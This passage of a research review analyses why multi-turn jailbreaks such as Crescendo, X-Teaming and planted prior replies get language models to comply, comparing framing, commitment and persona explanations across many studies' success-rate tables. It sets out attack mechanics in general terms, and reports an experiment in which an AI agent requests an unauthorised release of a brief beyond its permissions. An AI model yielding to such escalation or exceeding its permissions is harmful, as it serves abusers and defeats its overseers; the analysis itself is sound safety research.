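| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |

The judges matter far more than the number of tries. On GPT-4o, cutting the number of tries made no further difference once all three judges had to agree. One of the three was the judge that Weng and colleagues had used. Another, from Chain of Attack, is lenient with most methods, but it accepted less than half as many of their method's results as the judge they had used. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may suit that attack too well.

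Requiring three judges to agree is strict, because one judge's mistake turns a success into a failure. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the last column, but they are unlikely to be close to 94%. On GPT-5, repeated tries may leave little to explain, since ten independent tries with a 0.8% chance of success each would produce a rate of 7.6%.

The choice of judge also affects Li and colleagues' comparison of escalation with repetition. They used GPT-4o as the only judge, with instructions from JailbreakBench, which was also the source of Weng and colleagues' judge. The 71% success rate for escalation on GPT-4o would probably fall a long way if several judges had to agree. The 18% rate for repetition would probably fall too, but nobody knows whether it would fall proportionally. If escalation mainly produces replies that discuss a harmful subject without giving what the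 user asked for, the real gap between the two is smaller than 53 points.

Other escalating methods hold up much better. Crescendo, which also moves from harmless requests towards the target, still succeeded 67.3% of the time on GPT-4o when it had fewer tries and three judges had to agree. It reached 63.5% on Llama-3-70B, 45.9% on Llama-3-8B and 18.3% on GPT-5. Gradual conversations can therefore get fully harmful answers from some models, and most of Crescendo's success on GPT-4o doesn't depend on many tries or a generous judge.

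Zhang and colleagues later ran Crescendo on 21 models with a single, fairly strict judge. Its success rate ranged from 21.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.4% on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model.

These figures compare attacks with each other, not with a direct request, so they don't measure how much escalation adds. They also come from whole conversations, with no part removed to test its effect. Crescendo might succeed because its requests seem reasonable in context, because the earlier replies contain useful material, or because the model has already agreed several times.

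### The same final request with and without a history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) prepared 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive opinions. Seven models received each final message twice, once after the other four messages and the model's replies to them, and once alone in a new conversation. The wording was identical both times, including the user's stated reason for asking.

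| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
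| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This design rules out several other explanations for the 32.8-point rise in GPT-4o mini. The model gets one chance at the final request in both versions, and a difference in that request's wording can't explain the result. The messages are fixed in advance, so nobody can rephrase a request after a refusal or delete the refusal. The rise must therefore come from something in the first four turns.

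The rise looks more like an effect of framing than of a series of concessions. After several sober questions about a subject, the final request seems like part of a study of it. The model had conceded very little by then, because most of the early messages about illegal activities were questions that an encyclopaedia would answer, and only the fourth came close to the target. On the persona account, too, such harmless answers should make almost no difference.

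The harmless answers may still have set a pattern for the next reply, as may also have happened in Meincke and colleagues' 2025 drug experiment with the same model, but it would be a pattern of explaining things rather than giving in.

The results for offensive content are harder to explain with any single account. A history raised success on three of the OpenAI models but lowered it on GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, even though it had raised success on both with illegal activities. The user's early messages in this set asked for nothing objectionable, so they involved no real concessions either. A general tendency to stay consistent can't easily explain why the same model becomes more willing in one set and less willing in the other. Framing can, at least in principle, because the two sets used different framings. But the framing explanation is weak in that it allows either a rise or a fall and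 doesn't predict which will occur.

The OpenAI models granted 71% to 88% of the offensive requests when Kumarappan and Mujoo made them directly. These models would not normally refuse such requests, so compliance had little room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never complied in any condition.

The judge was also lenient. For illegal activities, it was instructed to count any hint of assistance as a success. For offensive content, a friendly opening word or certain formatting marks could be enough. Human raters agreed with the judge 98% of the time, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that the instructions were sensible. A model that has been discussing a crime in general terms may then give an overview of how it happens, which this judge would count as a success. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested conversation templates and chose the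 ones that worked best, so a typical conversation on these subjects would probably have a smaller effect.

### Which earlier turns matter

If the early turns mainly provide context for the target request, the turns closest to it should matter most. Weng and colleagues tested this by shortening their conversations in two ways. One version kept only the last few requests, which were already close to the target. The other kept the first few and then jumped to the target. Conversations that kept the last requests remained effective, while those that kept the first were much less so. Both versions had the same number of turns, so conversation length can't explain the difference.

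In Freedman and Fraser's sign experiment, even a small favour on a different subject greatly raised people's compliance. In Weng and colleagues' experiment with language models, a few mild requests on the relevant subject raised compliance comparatively little unless a more objectionable one followed them. The second result doesn't fit the idea that the first small "yes" starts a process that continues by itself.

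The effect of removing the late turns fits framing well, since the last requests resemble the target and the replies to them contain the most relevant material. But it also fits a precedent effect, because complying with a request almost as bad as the target is much stronger evidence of leniency than answering a harmless question. Removing the late turns takes away both the most relevant context and the largest concessions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

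Li and colleagues varied the order of the requests. Before each of 50 harmful target requests, they asked several questions that another group had already sorted by how objectionable they were. The questions became steadily worse in one condition, stayed mild in another, and came in random order in a third. All three conditions had the same number of turns.

| Model | Steadily worse | Mild throughout | Random order |
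|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the organisation of a conversation matters beyond its length. Averaged over the seven models, the steadily escalating series succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 77% for mild questions and 60% for the random order. On five of the models, though, mild questions did as well as the escalating series or came within 10 percentage points of it. Escalation made a large difference only on Llama-3 and Gemma, which were also among the hardest models to get a harmful answer from.

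This is hard for a simple precedent account to explain, because a model that has granted only mild requests has conceded less than one that has granted increasingly bad ones. On the two Vicuna models, the extra concessions apparently added nothing, although rates of 96% and 100% left almost no room for an increase. On Llama-3 and Gemma, the extra concessions may have added a lot, but the more gradual path to the target that came with them may have too.

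The poor results for random order on the Vicuna models show that the order of the questions can greatly change how well they work. A shuffled series may start with a very objectionable question, which reveals the user's purpose and may lead to an early refusal. It may also end with a mild question, which makes the target request a sudden escalation. An orderly series gives the user a more believable reason for the final request and a more consistent record of the model's agreement. Because rearranging the questions changes both the framing and the precedent, experiments on order can rule out length as the only cause but can't separate the effects of the other two.

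### Leaving out the model's replies

The framing view makes a distinctive prediction about conversations without the model's replies. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) came close to testing it in *One-Shot is Enough*. They took 537 conversations in which professional testers had got a model to give harmful answers, and combined the user's messages from each one into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. They then compared each prompt with the original conversation, in which the tested model replied to each message in turn.

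They used three layouts for the combined prompt. The table gives the success rate for each layout, from lowest to highest, and the rate at which at least one of the three succeeded.

| Model | Original conversation | Three combined layouts | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |
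| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise that a single prompt can beat the original conversation by up to 17.5 points. That figure is for the best of three layouts on GPT-4o, so the single prompt had three chances and the conversation had one. When each layout is compared separately, the single prompt did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, with an average gain of about 2 points. On Llama-3-70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversation.

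Even so, this is the best evidence for the third explanation. Across four models, the user's messages worked about as well without the model's intervening replies as with them. If the model's earlier agreement were the main reason these conversations succeeded, removing it should have made them succeed much less often.

Ha and colleagues removed the earlier assistant turns, but one answer could still have led to the next. The combined prompt told the model to answer every message in order, so it wrote its own answers to the early questions before it reached the last one. Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's earlier words have a particularly strong influence within a single reply.

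Two other differences between the conditions favour the combined prompt. First, the judge scored only the final reply in the original conversations, whereas a combined prompt produced one long reply answering all the questions, and a harmful passage anywhere in it could raise the score. Second, the testers had written their messages in response to another model, so a message might make little sense after a new model's reply.

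This result depends on the threshold for success. Ha and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they counted only replies with the maximum score, the combined prompt did worse than the conversation in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 31.7% with the conversation to between 15.6% and 22.9% with the combined prompt. The model's earlier replies may therefore help a user get a complete harmful answer, as a precedent or as material to build on, even if they aren't needed for a partial one. But the single reply also had to cover every question, which may have left less detail for the most harmful one.

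Ha and colleagues also gave both versions to Llama Guard 3, a model that only labels text as safe or unsafe. It labeled 66.1% of the original conversations safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the combined prompts, depending on the layout. Pressure to stay consistent with an earlier concession can't explain this difference, because the filter never made one. Spreading a harmful purpose over several turns apparently makes it harder to detect, which matches the framing view.

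Weng and colleagues instead kept the replies and changed the model. They saved the complete conversations that their method had produced with one model, then had other models answer the final request in each. Conversations made with Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral-7B, 74% on Qwen-2-7B and 70% on GPT-4o mini. Those made with GPT-4o mini succeeded 85% of the time on Mistral-7B and 64% on Qwen-1.5-7B.

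These results remove one problem with the main experiment. All the retries and deleted refusals took place with the first model, so they can't have selected for moments when the second model was likely to comply. The conversations' success rate was 11 to 30 points lower than the full method's on the same models, perhaps because the program could no longer adjust its requests to the model's answers. But the second model received both the user's messages and the planted replies, so either could explain the remaining success.

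### The user reads the replies too

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an attack matters most. They replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with the corresponding part of another method, keeping the tries and the judges the same. Replacing the part that writes the requests reduced success the most. Replacing the parts that reword a failed request or decide when to start over made a smaller difference.

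Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two most successful methods under the strict conditions, both base each new request on the model's last reply. Weng and colleagues' method prepares its requests in advance and changes them only after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues think that using the model's replies may explain the difference in success, although the methods also differ in other ways.

Li and colleagues' experiment with X-Teaming supports this view. They ran three versions, each with seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed one fixed plan. The second chose among several plans based on how well each was scoring. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation before choosing the next step.

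| Model | Fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice after reading the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Success rose by 20 to 28 points from the first version to the last, with no increase in conversation length. The second and third versions also had more plans to choose from, so not all of the rise came from reading the replies. A more skilful questioner may also get more concessions, which could have their own effect.

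In the birthday example, the joke about hair loss shows the user that the chatbot will make fun of a man's appearance. Hiding the joke from the chatbot before it answers again would remove any precedent effect, but the user would still have read it.

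## Whether it matters that the earlier words are the model's own

Suppose the user in the birthday example had pasted in the two jokes from a friend's email instead of asking the chatbot to write them. The chatbot would read the same jokes before the request for the humiliating speech, but in the user's message instead of its own replies. The explanations of escalation differ on whether this would make the chatbot less likely to write the speech.

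If models respond to commitment as people do, the jokes should have more influence when the chatbot wrote them, since people don't feel bound by what someone else agreed to. If the jokes matter only because they set the topic and supply material, it shouldn't matter who wrote them. On the persona account, labelling the jokes as the assistant's should raise compliance even if the label is false, because a cruel joke in an assistant turn is much stronger evidence that the assistant in this conversation writes cruel jokes than one from the user.

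A reply can be labeled as the model's own without the model having written it. If no hidden reasoning carries over, a word-for-word copy of a genuine reply, planted in the same place, gives the model the same input as the original, so whether the model wrote the words can't affect its behavior. A planted reply can then have a different effect from a genuine one only if the words differ, for example because the style is unfamiliar or the reply takes a position the model would not have taken.

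### Telling a model what it answered before

The simplest way to attribute words to a model is to tell it that they are its own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether breaking a promise is acceptable if it prevents serious harm. Each model first chose a position on a seven-point scale. They then picked a position the model had not preferred and presented the dilemma again, with a line saying that this position was the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if the model now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

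| Model | Described as the model's own answer | Described as the user's | Described as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o was about five times as likely to adopt a position when the line attributed it to GPT-4o rather than to another AI. All eight models adopted their own supposed answers more often than another AI's. Five were also clearly influenced more by their own supposed answer than by the user's, but the small difference in GPT-5.4 could be chance, and Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 showed no difference.

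The last five models in the table, which Wang and Koch class as newer, adopted their own supposed answers in only 13% to 41% of trials. Wang and Koch suggest that training against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user says, has weakened the effect. Age may not fully explain the difference, since elsewhere in the paper they group Phi-4, a small model, with the older ones.

The newer models seem to be influenced much more by an instruction than by a claim about what they said before. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position 85% of the time when instructed to consider it, compared with 12% when the position was presented as the model's previous answer. The other four newer models showed the same pattern, while GPT-4o showed the reverse (76% for the instruction and 90% for the previous answer).

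The line about the model's own answer began "Note that your previous answer was", so the effect could have come from "Note that", which directs the model's attention, or from "your". Wang and Koch removed each in turn, using 20 dilemmas and four models. Across the four models together, adoption fell significantly without "your" but not without "Note that", so they attribute the effect to "your".

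The results vary between models. GPT-4o adopted the position 81% of the time with both elements, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither, so the high rate required both. The combined figures hide much of this drop because GPT-4o had only 31 trials of the version with both elements, compared with 120 for each of the other models. The explanation fits Qwen-3.7-Max better. That model adopted the position 36% of the time with only "your", 33% with both elements and 10% with neither. The wording made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

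Wang and Koch also tested whether models would keep a position after adopting it. They presented the dilemma again, repeated the line containing the planted position and added an argument for the model's original choice. Seven models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. Wang and Koch compare this with commitment in people, but each challenge was a separate call that repeated the planted line and did not include the reply in which the model had adopted the position. The line had also already worked once in these trials, so it would often work again. GPT-4o kept about 24% of positions whether the line had attributed them to the model, the user or another AI, which doesn't suggest that it was more likely to keep a position because it was presented as its own.

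*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model was less willing to change its first answer when it could see that answer. This reluctance disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. In that case, the model changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference.

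Commitment and trust would each explain these results. The source's name is part of the text the model reads, and a model might give its own answers more weight because it treats them as more reliable than another AI's. The moral dilemmas also have no right answer, and models aren't trained to refuse position 3 on a seven-point scale, so a claim that can change a model's opinion may not overcome a trained refusal. Even for opinions, in five of the eight models, the chance of adopting the planted position fell significantly with each further step from the model's original one.

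### Marking text as the assistant's

In an ordinary escalating sequence, nobody tells the model that it wrote the earlier replies, so it can infer this only from their place in the transcript. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this placement can have more effect than an explicit statement of who wrote the text. They asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changes to computer code. In one version, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another, it appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the model's turn.

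In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the conversation presented the leak as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help. By contrast, explicitly telling a model that it or another model had written some insecure code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point.

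This seems to conflict with Wang and Koch's finding that a word or two could change GPT-4o's answers, but the tasks were quite different. Wang and Koch gave models only a number on a scale, so the claim about who had chosen it was most of the new information. In the code experiment, the models could evaluate the code itself.

A similar bias could make an escalating sequence more effective. If the chatbot judges its own joke about hair loss to be milder than the same joke from the user, a humiliating speech may look like a smaller step. This would resemble people's tendency to adjust their views to match their actions. But Khullar and colleagues measured only ratings and did not follow them with a request for something worse.

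The label has a strong effect inside only some models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same short, neutral descriptions in an assistant turn, a user's message or the developer's instructions, and compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the activity for text in the assistant turn was distinct from the activity for the other two versions. When asked who had written the text, only seven models answered "you" clearly more often for text in an assistant turn, and all seven were among the 13.

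To test whether these internal differences mattered, Li and colleagues edited six of the seven models. They replaced a small part of a model's internal activity for text in an assistant turn with its activity for the same text in a user's message. The models then stopped identifying the text as their own. The researchers also made similar edits during a game in which one player chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. The model saw a message whose writer claimed to have chosen the number, and had to work out which player it was. In models that could play the game properly, the edits often changed which role they took, even though they weren't asked who wrote the message. The internal differences can therefore affect what a model does as well as how it answers questions about authorship.

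Small formatting details can greatly affect whether a model identifies text as its own. Qwen3.8-27B normally identified text in an assistant turn as its own with a probability of 0.79, but this fell to 0.10 when Li and colleagues removed an empty reasoning block that the software normally puts in such turns. A researcher who plants a concession without the usual formatting could therefore weaken the effect being tested. If the persona account depends on the model identifying the text as its own, the account's predictions should also hold much better in some models than in others.

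### Inside a model during an escalating sequence

The studies above did not involve harmful escalation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens inside a model during Crescendo, the gradual method that held up well under strict judges. They studied Llama-3-8B and a version of it with extra training against harmful output. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to distinguish harmful replies to single requests from ordinary ones. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then applied it to the final, harmful reply in five successful Crescendo conversations.

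Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the final reply the same and changed only the text before it. As they included more of the conversation, the classifier tended to mark less of the reply as harmful. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, it consistently marked much more of the reply as harmful. The model apparently represented the harmful reply as more ordinary when it followed the conversation, which may be why it did not refuse.

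They then tested how much of this came from the model's own replies. In one version, they put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the markers of the assistant turns. The classifier's results barely changed. In another, they kept the turns but prevented the final reply from drawing directly on the model's earlier replies. This made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but had much less effect in others, where Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were the main influence.

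The content of the model's replies therefore mattered at least some of the time, but labelling it as the assistant's made no difference. This supports the view that earlier replies matter only as context. It is evidence against the commitment account and a persona account in which role markers carry much of the information.

This evidence is limited to two closely related small models and five conversations, all of which had succeeded. The classifier was trained on single exchanges, so it may partly detect something other than harm. The evidence also shows how a model processes an existing harmful reply, not how likely the model is to write one. Bullwinkel and colleagues do report that the single-message version generally still produced a harmful answer, but they don't give a success rate that would reveal a modest effect of the label.

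This may be compatible with the behavioural results, because removing the markers leaves other signs of who wrote the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that assistant-sounding text without markers produces the same internal activity as text in an assistant turn, and that style has the stronger effect when it conflicts with the markers. Llama-3-8B may therefore have treated the pasted replies as an assistant's. Wang and Koch's planted positions were numbers, with no style to identify an author, so a word such as "your" could make more difference there.

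The measurements also differ. A model can register who wrote a reply without that changing how harmful the reply looks. Since about half the models in Li and colleagues' study did not distinguish assistant turns internally, a label could easily influence GPT-4o but not Llama-3-8B.

### Replies that the model would not have written

Models don't always respond to planted replies as they do to their own. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated an action it had produced itself. GPT-5 rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 92% of the time when its own code was in its previous turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the figure was 99% even with the code in Claude's previous turn. The code was in an assistant turn in both cases, so that alone can't explain why only GPT-5 became less accurate. But in some other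 tasks, the bias also appeared with actions the model had not produced.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible reason for the difference. They gave each of five models its own and the others' answers to the same 20 questions, always in an assistant turn, and measured how certain it was about the next word. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, putting text in an assistant turn also increased certainty, whoever had written it.

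A model can show this effect without remembering that it wrote the earlier words. G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how predictable those words are to the model. An improbable word makes the model's next prediction less certain, and the model rarely writes words that are improbable by its own predictions. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was absent in models that had completed only the first stage of training.

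A genuine concession could therefore have more influence than a planted one simply because it is in the model's usual style. But greater certainty doesn't always mean greater compliance, since a model can also refuse with high certainty.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how often models reverse planted replies. They used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model preferred games from small studios or big-budget ones, and kept those that the model answered consistently. They then planted a reply stating the opposite preference and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as planted. When the researchers asked whether the reply was its own, it answered no for only about 9% of the planted replies and for none of the unaltered ones.

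An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models identified a reply as planted, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they went back on it. Wang and colleagues found that all eight models they tested were much more likely to go back on a planted reply if it went against their preference than if it matched it. A planted concession on a harmful subject will often be something the model would have refused to write, so the model may abandon it more readily than a genuine concession. If so, the experiment would understate the precedent effect. However, asking the same question twice invites a model to reconsider, whereas an escalating sequence moves on to a new request.

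Asking models whether they wrote a reply is not a reliable check for this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 denied producing 88% of the planted records in which an assistant had behaved badly, but the test had no genuine records of such behaviour for comparison. On coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

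A study that uses only genuine concessions again selects for conversations in which the model granted the earlier requests. Escalation can work without genuine replies, since the harmful conversations that Weng and colleagues moved between models often succeeded on a model that had written none of the earlier replies. That result can't show whether genuine replies would have worked better.

### Appealing to an earlier agreement

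An earlier concession can go unmentioned, or someone can use it as an argument by reminding the model that it has already agreed. According to Cialdini's account of people, such a reminder should strengthen the effect. On the persona account, a plain reminder adds little, because the model can already read the concession in the transcript.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested an appeal of this kind on AI agents, models that carry out tasks and can request actions. An agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model, agreed to prepare a brief and have the evidence checked, but it did not have its user's permission to release the brief. A second agent then proposed releasing it externally. In one version, the second agent asked the first to review the proposal on its merits. In the other, the second agent cited the first's earlier agreement as a reason to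 release the brief.

Boots ran 60 matched pairs of these conversations. The first agent's earlier agreement, the proposal and the permissions were the same within each pair, but the other agent appealed to the agreement in only one version. The first agent requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 conversations without the appeal and 58 of 60 with it. In 32 pairs, it made the request only with the appeal, and there were no pairs in which it made the request only without the appeal.

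The agreement was present both times, so its presence alone can't explain this difference. The wording of the appeal must have caused it. Meincke and colleagues' commitment experiment was a different test, because the model's earlier answer was in the conversation but the user never used it as an argument.

The silent agreement did not appear to raise the number of unauthorised requests. With no earlier agreement, the agent requested the release in all 60 conversations. The agreement included a promise to mark claims as verified only with supporting evidence, which may have made the agent more cautious. The appeal may then have undone most of that caution. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the conversations without an agreement had a different history.

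Besides reminding the agent of its earlier agreement, the appeal replaced the advice to review the proposal on its merits, and losing that advice could account for some of the increase. In the example Boots gives, the appeal wrongly described the earlier agreement as supporting the external release. The agent may have taken this as information about what it was allowed to do, without any pull towards consistency. The experiment used only one small model and two fictional tasks, and the agent was exceeding its permissions rather than producing harmful content.

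### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares genuine, planted and user-supplied versions of the same concession before the same harmful request. The reciprocity test by Meincke and colleagues comes fairly close, but it changed both the source of the related text and the wording around it.

A better experiment would begin by making the smaller request many times and saving the model's replies that grant it. Researchers would put each saved reply into an assistant turn in a new conversation and then make the target request. They would repeat this with another model's reply, matched as closely as possible for content and length. In a third version, they would put the tested model's reply, word for word, in the user's message instead. All three versions would start from the same granted requests, so keeping only the replies that granted the request could not explain a difference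 between them.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Compliance is the same in all three versions | The topic and the material matter, whoever supplied them |
| Compliance is lower only when the user supplies the reply | The assistant label matters |
| Compliance is lower when another model wrote the reply in the assistant turn | The model responds more strongly to wording like its own |

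The second result would fit both the commitment account and the persona account. A neutral reminder of the earlier reply, added to some conversations, could help distinguish them if it accurately described what the model had agreed to. The experiment would also need the direct request and a harmless reply as baselines, because a clear difference between the three versions would not show whether any of them raised compliance.

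The version in which the user supplies the text would be the hardest to get right, because doing so may make the user look suspicious, as may have happened in the reciprocity test. Researchers would need to try several ordinary ways of introducing the text, such as quoting it from an earlier chat or a document, and check whether the result stayed the same.

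## Whether an earlier yes helps and an earlier no hinders

If a concession works as a precedent, a refusal should too. A chatbot that has declined to write the joke about hair loss should then be less willing to write the humiliating speech. An earlier answer that raises no question of what is acceptable, such as advice on booking a room for the party, should make little difference.

The three explanations of escalation make different predictions here. On the persona account, a refusal can only lower later compliance, as in the worked example (from 6.9% to 2.4%). If the user makes the harmful request first and the model refuses it, compliance with the borderline request falls less, from 17% to 13%, because even a lenient assistant often refuses something harmful.

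Comparing models with people gives conflicting predictions about the effect of an earlier refusal. A wish to be consistent should make someone who refuses once more likely to refuse again, but people who refuse a large favour become more willing to grant a smaller one. On the framing view, the refusal itself has no effect, and any change in the model's later compliance comes from what the user said.

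### The same request after a planted yes or no

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both compliance and refusal by changing only the model's earlier replies. They took 50 questions from a computer-security forum whose answers could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Before each question, they planted two exchanges in which the user asked the same thing and the assistant either answered both times or refused both times. A reply counted as compliance only if it gave what the user wanted without holding back anything important.

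| Model | Direct request | After planted refusals | After planted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 48% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 40% | 72% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 50% | 88% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| All eight | 75.3% | 57.8% | 81.0% |

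The user's words are identical in the last two columns, so the 23-point gap between them is a precedent effect. It isn't quite a foot-in-the-door effect, because the earlier request was the target itself, not a smaller one. If the planted answers contained useful details, the model could also have repeated those details.

Refusals lowered compliance by 17.5 points, about three times as much as answers raised it. Some of this imbalance comes from the high starting point, which left little room for a rise. The persona account also predicts it, since a yes from a model that usually says yes reveals little, while a no is informative. As in the worked example, the rates after a yes and after a no should average out to the direct rate, once weighted by how common each reply is:

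0.753 × 81.0% + 0.247 × 57.8% = 75.3%

This exactly matches the direct rate, but some of the match must be luck, because the calculation assumes one earlier reply when there were two and pools models that behaved very differently. It fails badly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which complied less after either history than when asked directly.

There is stronger evidence that an earlier no hinders compliance than that an earlier yes helps it. In a repeat with 20 requests and five models, compliance was 93.0% for the direct request, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after answers, so the planted answers no longer helped. Even after refusals, the models granted clearly benign requests 397 times out of 400.

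To test whether any earlier yes was enough, Yang and colleagues inserted answers about resetting a password before 20 of the security questions. Compliance was 67.5%, compared with 76.9% after answers to the target question and 41.9% after refusals. This comparison doesn't include the direct request, so the password answers may have raised compliance or may only have avoided the drop that refusals cause.

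Another experiment in the same study counts against the idea that one concession makes the next more likely. In the planted conversation, the assistant worked through a task in stages and completed a limited version of it, and then the user asked for another version. Compliance averaged 57.2%, compared with 74.2% for the direct request, and it fell on six of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 20 of 75 requests, down from 67. The final message was worded differently from the direct request, which may explain some of the drop. But over half of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that still complied, so a record of having helped can apparently give a model more reason to refuse.

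### Do refusals persist?

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, had an automated questioner hold five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages. At least one reply was unsafe in 54.7% of the conversations. The first reply was a refusal in 29% of the conversations, and only 6.6% of those included an unsafe reply, which implies about 74% for the rest. They suggest that an early refusal makes it harder to get an unsafe reply later because the refusal stays in the conversation until the end.

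These figures can't show how much the refusal itself contributed. Models tend to refuse the most blatant openings, and those conversations might have failed anyway. Models refused 11.6% of the openings written by the researchers' own testers, but 49.2% of those from a public collection of blunter questions. Stricter models will also refuse more often on every turn, including the first.

The scoring widens the gap further, because a conversation counted as a success if any of its five replies was unsafe. Conversations that began with a refusal could succeed only in the remaining four replies, while the other group included conversations that had already succeeded on the first turn.

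Conversations that attract refusals may differ from those that don't, and researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the refusals themselves. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) inserted one or two exchanges in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then tried an attack on a different subject. One attack adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, it succeeded 60% of the time without the refusals, 12% with one and 4% with two. On another small model, QWen-7B, the rate fell only from 35% to 21%.

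They didn't test a harmless exchange of the same length, so any extra text might have made a string tuned for a shorter prompt less effective. But when they repeated the test with strings tuned to the longer prompt, the attack succeeded 40% of the time on average with two refusals, compared with 65% without any.

Wei and colleagues also tested the reverse, using examples of an assistant granting harmful requests. Ten such examples raised the success rate on Vicuna from 1% to 87%. Putting one refusal before them lowered it to 59%, and adding a second lowered it only to 56%.

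Their explanation of both results uses much the same logic as the persona account. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful writer, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each example shifts the weights. To bring the model within a small distance ε of purely harmful or purely safe behaviour, the following numbers of examples are enough:

harmful examples: k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

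refusals: k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

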